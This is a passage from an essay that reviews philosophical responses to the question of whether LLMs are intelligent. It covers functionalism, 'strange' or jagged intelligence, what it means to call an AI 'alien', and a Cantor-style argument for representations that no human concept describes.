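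In their reply, Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also conclude that similar answers can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had not seen before, but the three deny that this takes abstraction or flexible reasoning. In a study of how people and LLMs rate news sources, the two often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident ratings.

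That is true, but Block's intelligent Martians also think by a different process, and people are often overconfident. A process can also be statistical and still involve reasoning, as when a doctor estimates the chance of a disease from a patient's symptoms.

The two parts of the argument are also hard to reconcile. The reply cites Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard, and that definition measures an agent's success across a wide range of environments, regardless of how the agent achieves it. Someone who adopts it can say that LLMs don't yet succeed widely enough, but can't also object that they succeed in the wrong way.

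In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the commentary to functionalism, a theory of mind that he thinks has shaped ideas about AI since Turing. Functionalists identify mental states by what they do, which for most functionalists includes how the states affect one another inside the system. A look-up table has no such states, so a functionalist can deny that it is intelligent. The view that good answers are enough for intelligence, whatever happens inside the system, is closer to behaviourism.

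### A tangle of abilities

The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects more to the commentary's question than to its argument. In *Turing cycles*, he describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" that people mistake for one thing, and says that AI has it in one sense but not in another. He also notes that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence or of robots in films.

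In a discussion of judges on Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter cites research in which LLMs decide cases more like law students than like real judges. He says judges' written opinions often leave out their real reasons, such as political preferences, so an LLM that learns from the opinions has no access to those reasons. Another commenter replies that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. A bright alien who had read only the published opinions would indeed make the same mistakes. Leiter and the commenter both have a point, since the LLM is worse than an experienced judge at predicting judgments but may be much better than most people at applying the written law.

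Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a single linear scale of intelligence for a similar reason. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others and so doesn't fit the patterns we know from people. If a ten-year-old can do calculus, we can safely assume that she can also count the cats in a picture, but we can't safely assume the same of an LLM that can do calculus.

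The commentary has a partial answer to Magnus. A vague term can still apply clearly to some things, and a system that matched people on every ability grouped under "intelligence" would be at human level however those abilities were classified. LLMs are too uneven for that, so his "yes and no" seems right about the title question. That answer doesn't carry over to whether LLMs have any intelligence, because something can have a few of these abilities and lack the rest, as a dog does.

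Another commenter on Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?" It could be a model, one conversation with the model, or all the computing that a company runs. The question matters for rights and responsibility, but we can recognise intelligence without answering it first. If a signal from space contained a proof, we would know that something intelligent had produced it before we knew whether one creature or a million had sent it.

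### What "alien" means

Writers have compared LLMs to extraterrestrials since ChatGPT appeared. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to us in an eerily human way. The comparison conveys the surprise, but a real alien would know none of our languages and would have learned about the world without us, whereas an LLM learned mostly from human writing.

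Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish several things that people may mean by the word.

| What is alien | Meaning | Can people understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The system's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. | Yes, by testing it. |
| Goals | It aims at something its makers didn't intend. | Yes, if they can find out what the goal is. |
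| Ideas | It produces ideas that human researchers were unlikely to think of. | Yes, once they see them. |
| Representations | It uses distinctions that match no human concept. | Perhaps not. |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses "alien mind" mainly to refer to capabilities. The strange code in the Unique Games proof was alien in its ideas, since Moshkovitz could read it and say what was odd about it. Pierucci and colleagues focus on representations, and call those without an adequate human concept "xeno-representations".

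They argue that such things could exist because there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. Every description is a finite string of letters, so we can list them all as D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Suppose that an idealised model has infinitely many internal states, including s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Now define a property that each state sₙ has exactly when Dₙ is false of it. This property differs from each description Dₙ in the case of sₙ, so no description captures it.

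The argument is valid, but it applies equally to an idealised brain or an idealised cloud. It shows that indescribable distinctions exist in principle, but not that any LLM uses one. Pierucci and colleagues agree that experiments are needed to find out whether any LLM does. They also distinguish having a word from having a concept. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue where English has one, yet English speakers can see the difference.

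Minsky's sparseness argument gives a reason to expect fewer xeno-representations than the counting suggests. If useful ideas have few simple alternatives, a machine that learns about the same world should arrive at many of the same ones. Some evidence supports this. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Pierucci and colleagues discuss, AI models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when trained on different kinds of data. Later researchers corrected for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall similarity, though the models still tended to represent the same things as similar. Even if the models' representations matched perfectly, humans might not share their concepts.

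An alien representation would make an LLM's reasoning harder to follow, but it wouldn't make the LLM more or less intelligent. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can still study a representation by locating it, switching it on or off and measuring the effects, even if they can't say what it stands for. If replacing one changed the model's conclusion in a regular way, as replacing Texas with California did, researchers would know that the conclusion depended on that representation.
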